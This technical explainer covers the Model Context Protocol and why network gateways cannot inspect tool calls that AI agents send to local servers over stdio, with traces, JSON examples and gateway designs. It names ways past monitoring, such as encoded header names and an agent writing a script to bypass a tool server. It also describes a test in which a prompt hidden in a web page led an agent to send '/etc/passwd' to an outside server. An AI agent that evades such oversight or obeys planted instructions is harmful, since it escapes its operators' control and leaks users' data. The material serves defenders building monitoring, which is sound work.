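# Why Network Gateways Cannot See Tool Servers That Run over stdio

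## What are tool servers, the stdio transport and agent gateways?

A language model only produces text. When an AI agent queries a database or edits a file, the model writes the name of a tool and the arguments to pass, and an ordinary program does the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets an AI application list and call tools that separate programs offer. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

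Tool servers are the programs that offer the tools. Some run on a vendor's machines, and the application reaches them over the internet. Many others run on the user's computer, where the application starts them and exchanges messages with them directly. An organisation that wants to control its agents can put a gateway on its network. The gateway is a proxy that inspects tool calls and blocks the ones its rules forbid. Calls to remote servers can go through the gateway, but calls to a server that the application started on the same machine normally never leave that machine, so the gateway cannot inspect them.

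### From the model's request to a message

Suppose a company has a tool server in front of its sales database, with a single tool, `run_query`. The AI application connects to this server through a component called a client. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, each server gets its own client, so an application connected to five servers has five clients. In everyday use, though, "client" often means the whole application.

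Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing function calls as JSON text. A request carries an `id`, the name of a method and its parameters, and the reply repeats the `id` so that the client can match the two. The client starts by asking for the list of tools, and the server answers:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list", "params": {}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
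  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "run_query",
    "description": "Run an SQL query on the sales database",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"sql": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["sql"]}}],
  "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private"}}
```

The `inputSchema` describes the arguments the tool takes. The last line lets the client reuse the list for five minutes and keeps it out of shared caches.

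The application gathers such lists from all its servers and gives the combined set to the model along with the conversation. If the user then asks how many orders the database holds, the model may respond with a request for `run_query`. At this point the request is still only model output. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe the next step: the application parses the output, finds the request and rewrites it as a JSON-RPC message. The model itself never connects to the server. The client sends the call, and the server runs the query and replies:

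```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_query",
            "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"}}}

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "1842"}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The application can ask the user before it sends a tool call, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny the call. Once the message reaches the server, only the server and the database behind it can still check the call. A mediation point is any place where a program or a person can inspect a tool call and refuse it before the server acts.

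A tool call can fail in two ways. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a JSON-RPC error, which the client may or may not show to the model. A failure inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format, produces an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, which the client should pass to the model so it can correct the call and retry. A mediation point that refuses a call has to answer in one of these two forms, and the choice affects whether the model learns why the call failed.

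Real requests also carry a `_meta` field, which Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires to hold the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Earlier versions established these once, in a handshake at the start of each connection, but the revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). An inspector can now interpret a message without having seen the start of the connection. Clients normally add their name and version to `_meta` too, but the protocol doesn't verify these, so they are a poor basis for a security rule.

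### The two standard transports

The JSON-RPC messages have the same basic form whichever way they travel. MCP defines two standard ways of carrying them.

In the stdio transport, the client starts the tool server as a child process. Every process has standard input, output and error streams. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client writes requests to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, usually through pipes that the operating system holds in memory. Each message must fit on one line, so the client would remove the line breaks in the examples above. The server can write log messages to standard error, and the client may ignore them. There are no headers, so the method, arguments and metadata are all inside the message. To shut the server down, the client closes the server's standard input and waits for it to exit. According to the Agentic AI Foundation,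 which hosts MCP, the protocol was originally designed for this setting, with one desktop application and one local process. The November 2025 revision of MCP still advised clients to support stdio whenever possible.

Under Streamable HTTP, the tool server is a web service that runs independently of any client and can handle many clients at once. Clients send each message to the server's web address as a separate HTTP POST request, and the server replies with a single JSON object or with a stream of events that ends in the result. Since July, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has also required the client to copy the method and the tool name into two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so that equipment between the client and the server can route or refuse a call without parsing its body. A server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match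 it, because a request could otherwise name an approved tool in its header and a forbidden one in its body.

A local tool server can use Streamable HTTP instead of stdio, at an address that only programs on the user's own machine can reach.

### Configuration and credentials

Users rarely choose a transport by name. They paste an entry into a configuration file, and the kind of entry settles it. The file below, in one of the formats from VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, offers the sales database both ways:

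```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "sales-local": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/sales-db-server"],
      "env": {"DB_PASSWORD": "${DB_PASSWORD}"}
    },
    "sales-remote": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp.example.com/sales",
      "headers": {"Authorization": "Bearer ${SALES_TOKEN}"}
    }
  }
}
```

The first entry is a command with its arguments. `npx` runs a JavaScript package, fetching it first if the machine doesn't already have it. The second entry is a URL. Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is to use stdio if a server's instructions contain a command to run, and HTTP if they contain a URL. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, treats any entry without a `type` as stdio, so an entry with a URL but no `type` is an error.

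The source of the credentials depends on the transport. A stdio server should take them from its environment, the set of named values that a process receives when it starts. In the first entry, the client passes `DB_PASSWORD` to the server at launch, so the password doesn't have to appear in any MCP message. For HTTP, the protocol has an authorization framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access through a token. The client sends the token in the `Authorization` header of its requests. The second entry uses the same header for a fixed token, which is simpler to set up.

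In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. About 41% required no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers they spot-checked were tests or demonstrations, though one gave out more than 5,000 customer records. The count excludes servers that can only be reached from inside a company's network, so the figures may not hold for deployments behind a corporate gateway.

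### What a gateway does and where it stands

"Gateway" has no settled definition in this field. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft dated August 2026, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. Gaikwad surveyed twelve existing MCP products and found no two that an operator could swap without changing the configuration of a client or server. The draft uses "intermediary" as the general term for any component inserted into the path between a client and one or more servers, and treats "proxy", "gateway" and "sidecar" as synonyms. This definition includes even a relay that copies messages from one transport to another without reading them or controlling anything.

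The policy layer, as the draft calls it, makes an intermediary useful for control. A gateway with this layer in front of the sales database can authenticate the caller, for instance by checking a token. When the client asks for the list of tools, the gateway can remove the ones this caller may not use, so that they never reach the model. When a call to `run_query` arrives, it can check the arguments and refuse any SQL that deletes rows, and it logs the decision either way. The gateway needs to check calls as well as filter the list, because a client can still call a tool that wasn't on the list it received.

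A network gateway does this from the network path between client and server. The user may configure the client with the gateway's address, the server's operator may place the gateway in front of the server, or the network may divert traffic to the gateway without the client's involvement. Gaikwad explicitly rules out stdio for the last arrangement, which the draft calls transparent mode, because stdio has no network path to intercept. A local gateway runs on the user's machine, between the client and its servers, and applies the same kinds of rules. Other arrangements change how the server runs. A bridge runs a stdio server and makes it available at an HTTP address, while a container restricts the files and network connections the server can reach.

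Gateways are also called "network-layer" because they sit on the network path. The term is a little misleading, since in networking the network layer moves packets between addresses, and a device working only at that layer would see which machines were communicating but nothing about tools. Most of these gateways read HTTP messages, which is application-layer work. If the traffic is encrypted, as it usually is on the internet, the gateway or something in front of it has to decrypt it first. The two new headers are then enough to apply a rule about which tools an agent may call. To apply a rule about the SQL inside `run_query`, the gateway needs the message body, unless the server's developer has marked that argument for copying into a header as well.

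Computer security researchers have long asked how much traffic a gateway must see before anyone can rely on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) set three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that decides whether a program may access a piece of data. The system must invoke it on every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the first requirement a general design principle called complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. A gateway that checks every call to remote servers but receives none of the calls to local ones fails this requirement even if it meets the other two, and it can't provide a complete record of what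 was accessed, however good its rules are.

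## Why does no network proxy see a tool call sent over stdio?

When a client calls a stdio server, the kernel (the core of the operating system) copies the message from one process to another on the same machine, without using any network equipment. For example, suppose a user has configured a file server with the command `node files-server.js /home/ana/project`, and the model generates a call to the server's `read_file` tool with the path `notes.txt`.

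### The call as a series of system calls

A process can't open a file or start another program by itself. It has to ask the kernel, through a system call. For each file or channel that the kernel opens, it returns a small number called a file descriptor. By convention, descriptor 0 is standard input, 1 is standard output and 2 is standard error. Below is a simplified trace for a Linux client that uses true pipes, such as one built with tower-mcp, an MCP library for the Rust language:

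```text
client  pipe2([5, 6], O_CLOEXEC)     requests: write to 6, read from 5
client  pipe2([7, 8], O_CLOEXEC)     replies: write to 8, read from 7
client  fork()                       start a child as a copy of the client
child   dup2(5, 0)                   standard input = request pipe
child   dup2(8, 1)                   standard output = reply pipe
child   execve("node", ["files-server.js", "/home/ana/project"])
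client  close(5), close(8)           give up the server's two ends
client  write(6, <tool call>)
server  read(0)                      returns the tool call
server  openat("/home/ana/project/notes.txt"), read, close
server  write(1, <result>)
client  read(7)                      returns the result
```

A pipe carries data in one direction, so the client creates two, one for requests and one for replies. It then calls `fork` to create a child process, which is a copy of the client and has the same open descriptors. The child connects its standard input to the request pipe and its standard output to the reply pipe, then calls `execve` to replace the client's program with Node.js, which runs the file server. During that call, the kernel closes the original pipe descriptors because they are marked `O_CLOEXEC`, but leaves the copies on descriptors 0 and 1 open.

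The server is already connected to the client when its own code starts running, because it inherits its ends of the two pipes from the client, its parent process. The client doesn't request a connection from a listening server, and neither program needs the other's address.

Clients launch servers in different ways. On macOS, libuv, the library that starts processes for Node.js programs, normally uses a single call, `posix_spawn`, because `fork` had become slow for applications that contain a JavaScript engine. On Linux, libuv opens an extra pipe that closes automatically if `execve` succeeds. If `execve` fails, the child writes the error number into that pipe, so the error also reaches the client without crossing a network. When the launch command is `npx`, the client's child is `npx`, and the server runs in another process that inherits the same streams.

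A client may also launch the same server twice, but like the other variants, this doesn't give the server an address. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* describes an optional mode of the official TypeScript kit in which the client first starts a short-lived copy of the server to find out which protocol version it supports. Some older servers exit if they receive any request before the handshake, and using a separate copy keeps such an exit from ending the real connection.

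Once the server is running, the client writes the tool call to descriptor 6 as one line of JSON:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"read_file","arguments":{"path":"notes.txt"},"_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28","io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

The client's `write` copies this line into a buffer in the kernel, and the server's `read` copies it from the buffer into the server's memory. According to the Linux man-pages' *pipe(7)*, the buffer normally holds 65,536 bytes. If the file server returns a larger file, its `write` must wait until the client reads part of the reply and makes room.

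The kernel treats data sent over stdio as a stream of bytes and doesn't record where each message ends, so line breaks separate the messages. In the source code that Model Context Protocol publishes, the official Python client collects whatever each read returns and splits it at the line breaks. A server must therefore write only MCP messages to its standard output, since a stray debugging line would end up among the replies.

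The Model Context Protocol specification for stdio states, "There is no header layer," so the line also carries the request's metadata. All calls share one connection, so the client can't cancel a single call by closing the connection. Instead, it sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the `id` of the call to cancel.

The trace contains no IP address, name lookup, TCP connection or TLS session (TLS is the encryption HTTPS uses). A packet capture running throughout the call would record none of these messages, even if it covered the machine's internal loopback interface. The file server might open its own internet connections, but that traffic would be separate from the MCP exchange between client and server.

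Shutdown also works through descriptors. The client closes its write end of the request pipe, and once no process holds that end open, the server's next `read` returns end-of-file. This is the only graceful shutdown signal that works on every operating system, so servers should exit promptly when they receive it. The `O_CLOEXEC` flag closes the copy of the write end that the child inherits from `fork`. If that copy stayed open, the server would itself keep the pipe open and never receive end-of-file.

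If the server doesn't exit within a reasonable time, the client kills it (tower-mcp waits five seconds). If the server crashes, the client should start a new one, and the new process gets new pipes. A monitoring tool that had managed to attach to the old pipes would have to find the new ones and attach to them.

### The same call over Streamable HTTP

Now suppose that the organisation runs the file server at `https://files.example.com/mcp`. The client sends the same JSON, but it has to find the server first, and it relies on other equipment to get there. A gateway can attach at six places along the way:

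1. The client reads the URL from its configuration. An administrator can put the gateway's URL there instead, and the gateway then forwards calls to the real server.
2. The client looks up the IP address for `files.example.com`. The organisation's name server can answer with the gateway's address.
3. The client checks its proxy settings. If the machine has any, and the client's HTTP library honours them, the client connects to the proxy and asks it to reach the server.
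4. The client opens a TCP connection, and its packets pass through routers and firewalls. These can block the connection or divert it to a gateway, whatever the client's own settings are.
5. The client sets up a TLS session. A gateway that has received diverted traffic can end the session itself and open a second one to the server, provided that the client trusts a certificate authority controlled by the organisation.
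6. The client sends the HTTP request. A gateway with access to the decrypted request can apply rules to its headers and its body.

Some of these are much easier to avoid than others. A program can ignore proxy settings, and a user can edit a configuration file, but packets must still cross the company's network if it is the machine's only way out. Most organisations that are serious about control would want at least the routing rule and would use the configured URL as the normal way in.

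The request itself looks like this under the July 2026 revision:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
Mcp-Param-Path: notes.txt

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call", ...}
```

The last four headers repeat information from the body. Every request must include the protocol version and method headers, and requests that call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt must also include `Mcp-Name`. `Mcp-Param-Path` appears only if the file server's developer marked the `path` argument for copying, which the Model Context Protocol specification allows only for single strings, integers and booleans. If a tool took a list of paths, a gateway would have to read the body to check them.

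Before these headers existed, gateways had to parse request bodies to apply any rule about tools. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers gives this as its motivation, saying that load balancers had to decrypt the traffic and parse the whole JSON body to find a tool's name. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* describes the same problem for gateways, which couldn't tell a request for the tool list from a tool call without parsing. In most of the deployments that the Agentic AI Foundation had seen, operators never wrote such rules, and MCP traffic went through ungoverned. This is an impression rather than a count, but it's plausible because parsing bodies at a gateway takes a lot of work to set up.

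Encoded names can get past a gateway that relies on headers. A client must convert a name to Base64 if it contains characters that aren't safe in a header, and servers decode the value before they compare it with the body. A request that encoded a name that doesn't need it, such as `read_file`, would presumably pass that comparison too, so a gateway that matches the raw text of the header could let through a tool it is supposed to block. The specification therefore requires equipment that inspects these values to decode them.

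The other problem is older protocol versions. Version 2 of the official TypeScript SDK still uses the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one, and 2025 requests don't have the method and name headers. Even if an older client adds them, the server isn't required to check them against the body. The specification recommends that a gateway with header-based rules reject requests that use older versions. An operator who can't turn those clients away has to keep parsing request bodies.

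None of the six places exists for the file server on stdio. Its configuration entry has a command instead of a URL, so the client has no name to look up. Proxy settings don't apply to a pipe. The client sends no packets through a router, starts no TLS session, and makes no HTTP request.

Of the things stdio lacks, headers matter least. Before July 2026, gateways inspected MCP over HTTP by parsing bodies, and they could parse lines of JSON from a stdio client just as well if they received them. The launch command is the nearest thing stdio has to a URL. An administrator can edit it to start a wrapper in front of the server, but the wrapper runs on the user's machine and the network gateway still receives nothing.

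### HTTP on the same machine

Local calls don't leave the machine. This is a common explanation for why a network gateway can't see stdio calls, and it's correct, but it applies equally to a local server that uses HTTP. Suppose the file server listens at `http://127.0.0.1:8080/mcp`. The address 127.0.0.1 is a loopback address, so the kernel delivers anything sent there back to the same machine. The client opens a TCP connection and sends a complete HTTP request, but a gateway elsewhere on the network receives nothing.

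Unlike a stdio server, this server has an address. An administrator can start a local gateway on port 9090, point the client's configuration at it, and have the gateway forward calls to port 8080. Neither the server nor the way it starts has to change. A firewall rule on the machine can redirect the connection without any change to the client's configuration. Because local HTTP servers usually don't encrypt their traffic, a packet capture on the loopback interface can record every call.

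| Place to attach | HTTP to a loopback address | stdio |
|---|---|---|
| Configured URL | Can point to a local gateway | The entry holds a command |
| Name lookup | Usually none, or `localhost` | None |
| Proxy settings | Clients often skip them for loopback | Don't apply |
| Routing | No router, but the machine's firewall can redirect | No packets |
| TLS | Usually absent, so the traffic is readable | Absent |
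| HTTP headers | The same as for a remote server | None |

It's harder to put a loopback server behind a *network* gateway. If the administrator puts the network gateway's URL in the configuration, calls reach the gateway, but it can't forward them to the file server at 127.0.0.1, because on the gateway that address refers to the gateway itself. The file server would have to listen on an address that other machines can reach, but the specification recommends that local servers accept connections only on the loopback address. For a server that follows this recommendation, the practical choice is a local gateway or a program on the same machine that relays calls from the network.

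Having an address also exposes a server to attack. Any program on the machine, including a web browser, can try to connect to port 8080. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious website changes the IP address behind its own name to 127.0.0.1. The browser still allows the site's scripts to contact that name, so they can send requests to the local tool server. To prevent this, MCP servers that use HTTP must check the `Origin` header, in which the browser names the site a request came from. A stdio server has no address, so a web page can't attack it this way and a firewall can't redirect its traffic.

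### Socket pairs and named pipes

The trace above used true pipes, and a lot of real clients don't. The stdio client in the official TypeScript kit runs only in Node.js environments, according to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, and the Node.js documentation warns that the channels it calls pipes "are not actual Unix pipes". Libuv creates each of them as a pair of connected sockets. On Linux, the start of the trace becomes:

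```text
client  socketpair(AF_UNIX, SOCK_STREAM)     requests
client  socketpair(AF_UNIX, SOCK_STREAM)     replies
```

A network tool can't intercept the sockets that `socketpair` creates, even though programs also use sockets for internet connections. These are `AF_UNIX` sockets, which only join processes on the same machine, and according to the Linux man-pages' *unix(7)*, the two in a pair have no name. The kernel returns them already connected, so the client never calls `connect` with an address that a redirection rule could match. On Linux, `socketpair` can't create an internet connection. The Linux man-pages' *socketpair(2)* lists only two supported socket families, `AF_UNIX` and TIPC, a protocol for communication inside computer clusters.

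The choice between a pipe and a socket pair matters to someone who wants to tap the channel on the machine itself. Linux lists each process's open descriptors under `/proc`, and a program can sometimes open a channel through its entry there. On a mailing list, a developer who signed as dave reported that this worked for the child processes of Node 0.6, which used true pipes, and failed after Node 0.8 switched to socket pairs. His test only had a child reopen its own standard input, but an outside tool would run into the same problem. Even with a true pipe, this is a bad way to listen in, because reading from a pipe removes the data and the server would not receive the messages the tool had read.

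Windows complicates the claim that stdio has no address. libuv uses named pipes there, and even anonymous pipes are implemented as named pipes with unique names, according to Microsoft's *Anonymous Pipe Operations*. Named pipes on Windows can also connect processes on different machines.

But the name isn't in the configuration file, and an MCP client doesn't look it up to find its server. libuv creates two ends that are already connected, keeps one for the client and gives the other to the child process. Changing a name wouldn't send the next call to a gateway, so for this purpose the Windows channel behaves like the Unix ones. libuv's documentation uses "pipe" for all of these channels, and the rest of this text does too.

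### The same messages over TCP

Nothing in the messages makes them invisible to a gateway. The Model Context Protocol specification lets developers build custom transports, and recommends that a transport over TCP reuse the stdio message format because it works there unchanged.

Suppose a developer moved the file server to another machine, where it listened on TCP port 9000. The client would write the same line of JSON with the same `write` call. But to get a descriptor to write to, it would first have to call `connect` with an IP address and a port, and the line would then leave the machine in packets. An operator could put a gateway in the path of those packets by changing the configured address, the name lookup or the routing. The tool call would then reach the gateway, though many existing products would fail to parse it because it would arrive as a line of JSON with no HTTP request around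 it.

A Unix domain socket with a path in the file system, such as `/tmp/files.sock`, keeps its traffic inside the machine, as a pipe does, but the path gives it an address. A local gateway could listen at that path and forward what it receives to the server at another path.

A stdio entry can also launch a server on another machine. If the launch command is `ssh build-host files-server`, the client starts `ssh` as its child process and writes the tool call to a pipe. `ssh` then encrypts the call and sends it to `build-host`, where the file server reads it from its own standard input. Packets cross the network, but a gateway can record only an SSH connection to `build-host`.

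## What traces of a stdio server does a network gateway still see?

A network gateway can't see a stdio server's MCP messages, which stay in a pipe between two processes, but it can inspect other traffic connected with the server. The server is an ordinary program and can open network connections of its own. The application that launched it also exchanges messages with a language model, usually over the internet, and the launch command may download the server's code. Gerstenhaber and Johnson's statement in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that local stdio servers "never generate network traffic" is therefore true only of the MCP messages.

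### Servers that stay on the machine

The file server, `node files-server.js /home/ana/project`, leaves the fewest traces. If the model generates an edit to `notes.txt`, the server changes the file on the local disk, and no packet leaves the machine. If the project folder were on a network drive, the kernel would send the edit to a storage server. A gateway could record that as file traffic, but the traffic would contain no reference to a tool.

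If the sales database runs on the same laptop as the server that offers `run_query`, the server connects to it at a loopback address or through a Unix domain socket, so a gateway elsewhere again receives nothing. *We Empowered AI Agents With 'Hands,' Now We Require Kernel-Level Vision* (Ekbote, 2026) includes file reads and local database queries among the actions that a traditional firewall may miss. If the company moved the database to another machine, the queries would cross the network in the database's own protocol. Most HTTP gateways can't parse that protocol, but a database firewall could, and it would recover nearly the whole tool call because the only argument of `run_query` is the SQL.

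### A server that calls GitHub's API

GitHub (2026), the code-hosting service, offers its tool server in a remote version and a local one. The local version runs over stdio and takes an access token from its environment. Suppose the model asks it to open an issue, which is a bug report or task, in the repository `acme/shop`. The client writes this line to the pipe (without the `_meta` field here):

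```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"issue_write","arguments":{"method":"create","owner":"acme","repo":"shop","title":"Checkout fails","body":"Error 500 on payment"}}}
```

The server then sends roughly this request over HTTPS:

```http
POST /repos/acme/shop/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <token>
User-Agent: github-mcp-server/1.4.0 (example-client/3.2)
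Content-Type: application/json

{"title":"Checkout fails","body":"Error 500 on payment"}
```

A gateway that doesn't decrypt TLS can still record the destination, usually including the host name, and the time and size of the exchange. A proxy that decrypts TLS can also read the path, token, body and GitHub's reply, and it can block the request. A rule against POST requests to that path would apply to every program on the machine, including a script that the agent wrote to avoid the tool server. A gateway that checks only MCP calls would miss the script's requests.

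The `User-Agent` header is a useful clue. In GitHub's published source code, the server puts its own name there and adds the client's name when it receives the `initialize` request. The July 2026 revision removed the handshake that includes this request, so the code presumably wouldn't add the client's name for a client that uses the new protocol. Any program can also send the same header, and many servers don't set a distinctive one.

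The request doesn't contain the name of the tool. Here a gateway could guess it, but other calls are harder to reconstruct:

| Client to server, over the pipe | Server to GitHub, over HTTPS |
|---|---|
| `issue_write` with the method `create` | One request with the title and text |
| `search_issues` with a query, an owner and a repository | One search string that combines all three |
| `get_repository_tree` with `path_filter` set to `src/` | A request for the tree, without the filter |
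| `tools/list` | Nothing, because the server builds the list itself |

GitHub's API has no filter for trees, so the server applies `path_filter` after it receives the reply. A proxy would record the same request whether the model asked for one folder or for everything. Some of the server's requests use GraphQL, a query language. These all go to a single path, so a proxy has to parse the query in the body to find out what they do.

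Some requests aren't triggered by a tool call. If the user's token is of the older type that begins with `ghp_`, the server queries GitHub at launch for the token's permissions, so that it can leave out tools the token can't use. In a log of API traffic, this query would look like agent activity.

The bigger gap is that a request doesn't show what caused it. Two agents that share a token can send identical requests, and so can the user's own scripts. An investigator could learn from the log that someone used Ana's token to open the issue, but not whether Ana asked for it or the model followed an instruction hidden in a web page.

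With the remote version of the server, the gateway receives the tool call, including `issue_write` and all of its arguments, but cannot see the work that follows, which happens on GitHub's side. GitHub reads values from the new MCP headers for logging and to scan for secrets (GitHub, 2026).

### A relay to a remote server

Some stdio servers have no tools of their own. *MCP Remote* documents `mcp-remote`, a program for clients that can launch local servers but can't connect to remote ones. It forwards the client's messages to a remote server over HTTPS. docs.rs' *mcp-relay* sums up the job of a similar program as "read stdin, POST it, write response to stdout". A configuration entry looks like this:

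```json
"sales-remote": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["mcp-remote", "https://mcp.example.com/sales"]
}
```

The entry has a command, so an inventory based on configuration files would count this as a stdio server. But the tool call leaves the machine as an MCP message, and a gateway that decrypts it can read the tool's name and arguments and block the call. An administrator can also replace the URL in `args` with the gateway's address. The server can therefore be controlled much more like a remote server than a local one.

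The relay `mcp-remote` uses proxy settings only if the user adds the `--enable-proxy` flag, so a gateway that depends on those settings would miss its traffic unless the network also blocked direct connections. If the gateway decrypts TLS, the relay has to trust the organisation's certificate authority, which may require another setting in the entry. The `--ignore-tool` flag makes the relay hide matching tools and block calls to them on the user's machine, so the gateway never logs those attempts. A relay also has to construct the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers itself, and one built for an older protocol version may not do so.

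The gateway also has to recognise the traffic as MCP. Cloudflare first searched its logs for host names and paths that contained terms such as `mcp`, according to Gerstenhaber and Johnson. This search missed servers at ordinary URLs and sometimes matched unrelated services. Cloudflare's newer detector looks for the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header in decrypted requests. A request with the header is very probably MCP, but a request without it may be too, because protocol versions before June 2025 didn't define the header and clients that still use the handshake may omit it from their first request. An operator can catch some of the rest by scanning request bodies for method names such as `tools/call`.

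### Traffic between the application and the model

When a provider hosts the model, even the file server leaves a detailed trace on the network, though it sends nothing itself. The connection to the provider carries the tool lists, the model's requests and the results.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange for tools that the application runs. Tools on stdio servers are among these. The exchange has four steps:

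1. The application sends the conversation to the model API. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, it declares the tools in a parameter called `tools`, which includes their names, descriptions and input schemas.
2. The model's response contains a `tool_use` block with the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool, in this case by writing a message to the pipe.
4. The application sends a new request with the earlier conversation, the model's response and a `tool_result` block.

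In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call to read `notes.txt` would produce these two blocks, the first in the model's response and the second in the application's next request:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "read_file",
 "input": {"path": "notes.txt"}}

{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
 "content": "Call the supplier on Monday."}
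```

A proxy that decrypts this traffic can therefore read the tool's name, its arguments and the contents of the file. It can also read the user's prompt and connect the call to a conversation, which is impossible from the GitHub API request alone. Because the application resends the conversation each time, a proxy that missed one response could find the same block in the next request.

Putting a proxy on this path is often fairly easy. An application may use dozens of tool servers but only one model provider, and some applications, including Claude Code, let users set the model API's address. Other applications send the conversation to their vendor's servers first, in a format the vendor may not document.

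The `tool_use` block has no field for the transport, so a proxy can't determine from the name `read_file` whether the tool belongs to a stdio server, a remote server or the application itself. Claude Code includes the MCP server's name in the tool's name, which helps identify the source, but other clients may not.

#### Can the proxy stop a call?

A proxy between the application and the model can block a call to a stdio tool, because the `tool_use` block passes through the proxy before the application runs anything. The proxy could replace the block with a short explanation. It would also have to change the response's `stop_reason` field, which otherwise signals that the application should run a tool. Providers often stream responses in small pieces, so the proxy must hold back each block until the arguments are complete. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) had to write code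 to reassemble such streams for a tool that monitors agents.

A cruder rule that is easier to apply has the proxy delete a forbidden tool from the `tools` parameter, so that the model never receives its description. A rule that acts on `tool_result` blocks can't stop the call, because the tool has already run. It can keep a file's contents from reaching the provider, but it can't undo a deletion.

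The provider runs a few tools itself, such as Anthropic's web search, and those calls have normally finished before the response reaches the proxy. This doesn't affect stdio servers, whose tools always run on the client's side.

#### What the model's traffic leaves out

A gateway on the model path can mediate tool calls that the model requests, but an application can also use a server without a preceding `tool_use` block. It requests the list of tools on its own, and it may let the user run a tool or attach a file by hand. The server's code also starts running when the client launches it, possibly before the user has typed anything.

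The server may also receive a different call from the one in the model's response, or none at all. The user may refuse the call, and Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe client hooks, which are checks that run after the model has chosen a tool and can deny the call or remove data from its arguments. A `tool_use` block is therefore more reliable evidence of what the model asked for than of what the server received.

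Model traffic is weaker still as evidence of what the server did. A malicious file server could read a private key along with `notes.txt` and return only the notes, and the model traffic would look normal. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of problem a semantic gap, because model traffic records what an agent intends and system calls record what happens on the machine, but neither record alone connects the two. AgentSight collects both on the machine. In one test, the researchers told an agent to build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the system's account file, `/etc/passwd`, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model identified the attack from that trace.

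AgentSight links a model's response to later actions by which process started which, by timing, and by matching text such as file names. A gateway that received both the model traffic and the GitHub traffic could use timing and matching text. If the model requested an issue titled "Checkout fails" and a POST request with that title followed a second later, the gateway could fairly safely link the two. But it wouldn't know which process had sent the request, so on a machine with several busy agents it would sometimes have to guess. It also couldn't link a response to the reading of the private key in the earlier example, because reading a local file sends no packets.

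This trace also disappears if the model runs on the user's own machine, because the application then reaches the model at a loopback address or loads it into its own process. An agent that uses a local model and the local file server could work without sending any traffic through a network gateway.

### Package downloads at launch

Many configuration entries start a server with `npx` or its Python counterpart, `uvx`, and either command may have to download the package first. `npx` normally prompts the user before downloading, but it skips the prompt and proceeds when standard input isn't a terminal. A stdio server's standard input comes from the client, so the download goes ahead without a prompt even if the entry lacks the `-y` option.

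A gateway can recognise these downloads. Cloudflare's *Detect and control software package downloads with package registry security* (2026) describes a feature that extracts the package's name and version from the request URL, again only if the gateway decrypts TLS. It works for internal mirrors as well as public registries because it checks the URL's format and ignores the host name. An administrator could block `@example/sales-db-server`, or just one compromised version of it, and the server would fail to start on any machine that had to download it.

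The download is patchy evidence that a server was installed, and it doesn't show whether the agent ever called a tool. Nothing in the URL marks a package as a tool server, so the gateway needs a list of package names to look for. Later launches may leave no trace. According to Astral, the company that develops `uvx`, the command fetches the latest version on its first run and then reuses the cached copy until someone clears or refreshes the cache or asks for another version, so a laptop could download a server once and run it for months.

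Temporary machines are easier to track because they often start with an empty cache. Willison's *Using uvx in GitHub Actions in a cache-friendly way* gives a recipe to stop automated jobs from contacting the Python package registry on every run.

This check misses servers that reach the machine in other ways. GitHub distributes its local server as a Docker image, which isn't one of the seven package types that Cloudflare's feature covers. The command `node files-server.js` runs a file that is already on the disk, so it downloads nothing.

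## Why are tool servers still run over stdio, and what has gone wrong?

Developers keep publishing stdio servers because they are easy to write and install and can work directly on the user's files. But since the client starts the server by running a command, a bad configuration entry can do damage before any tool is called.

### What the design offers

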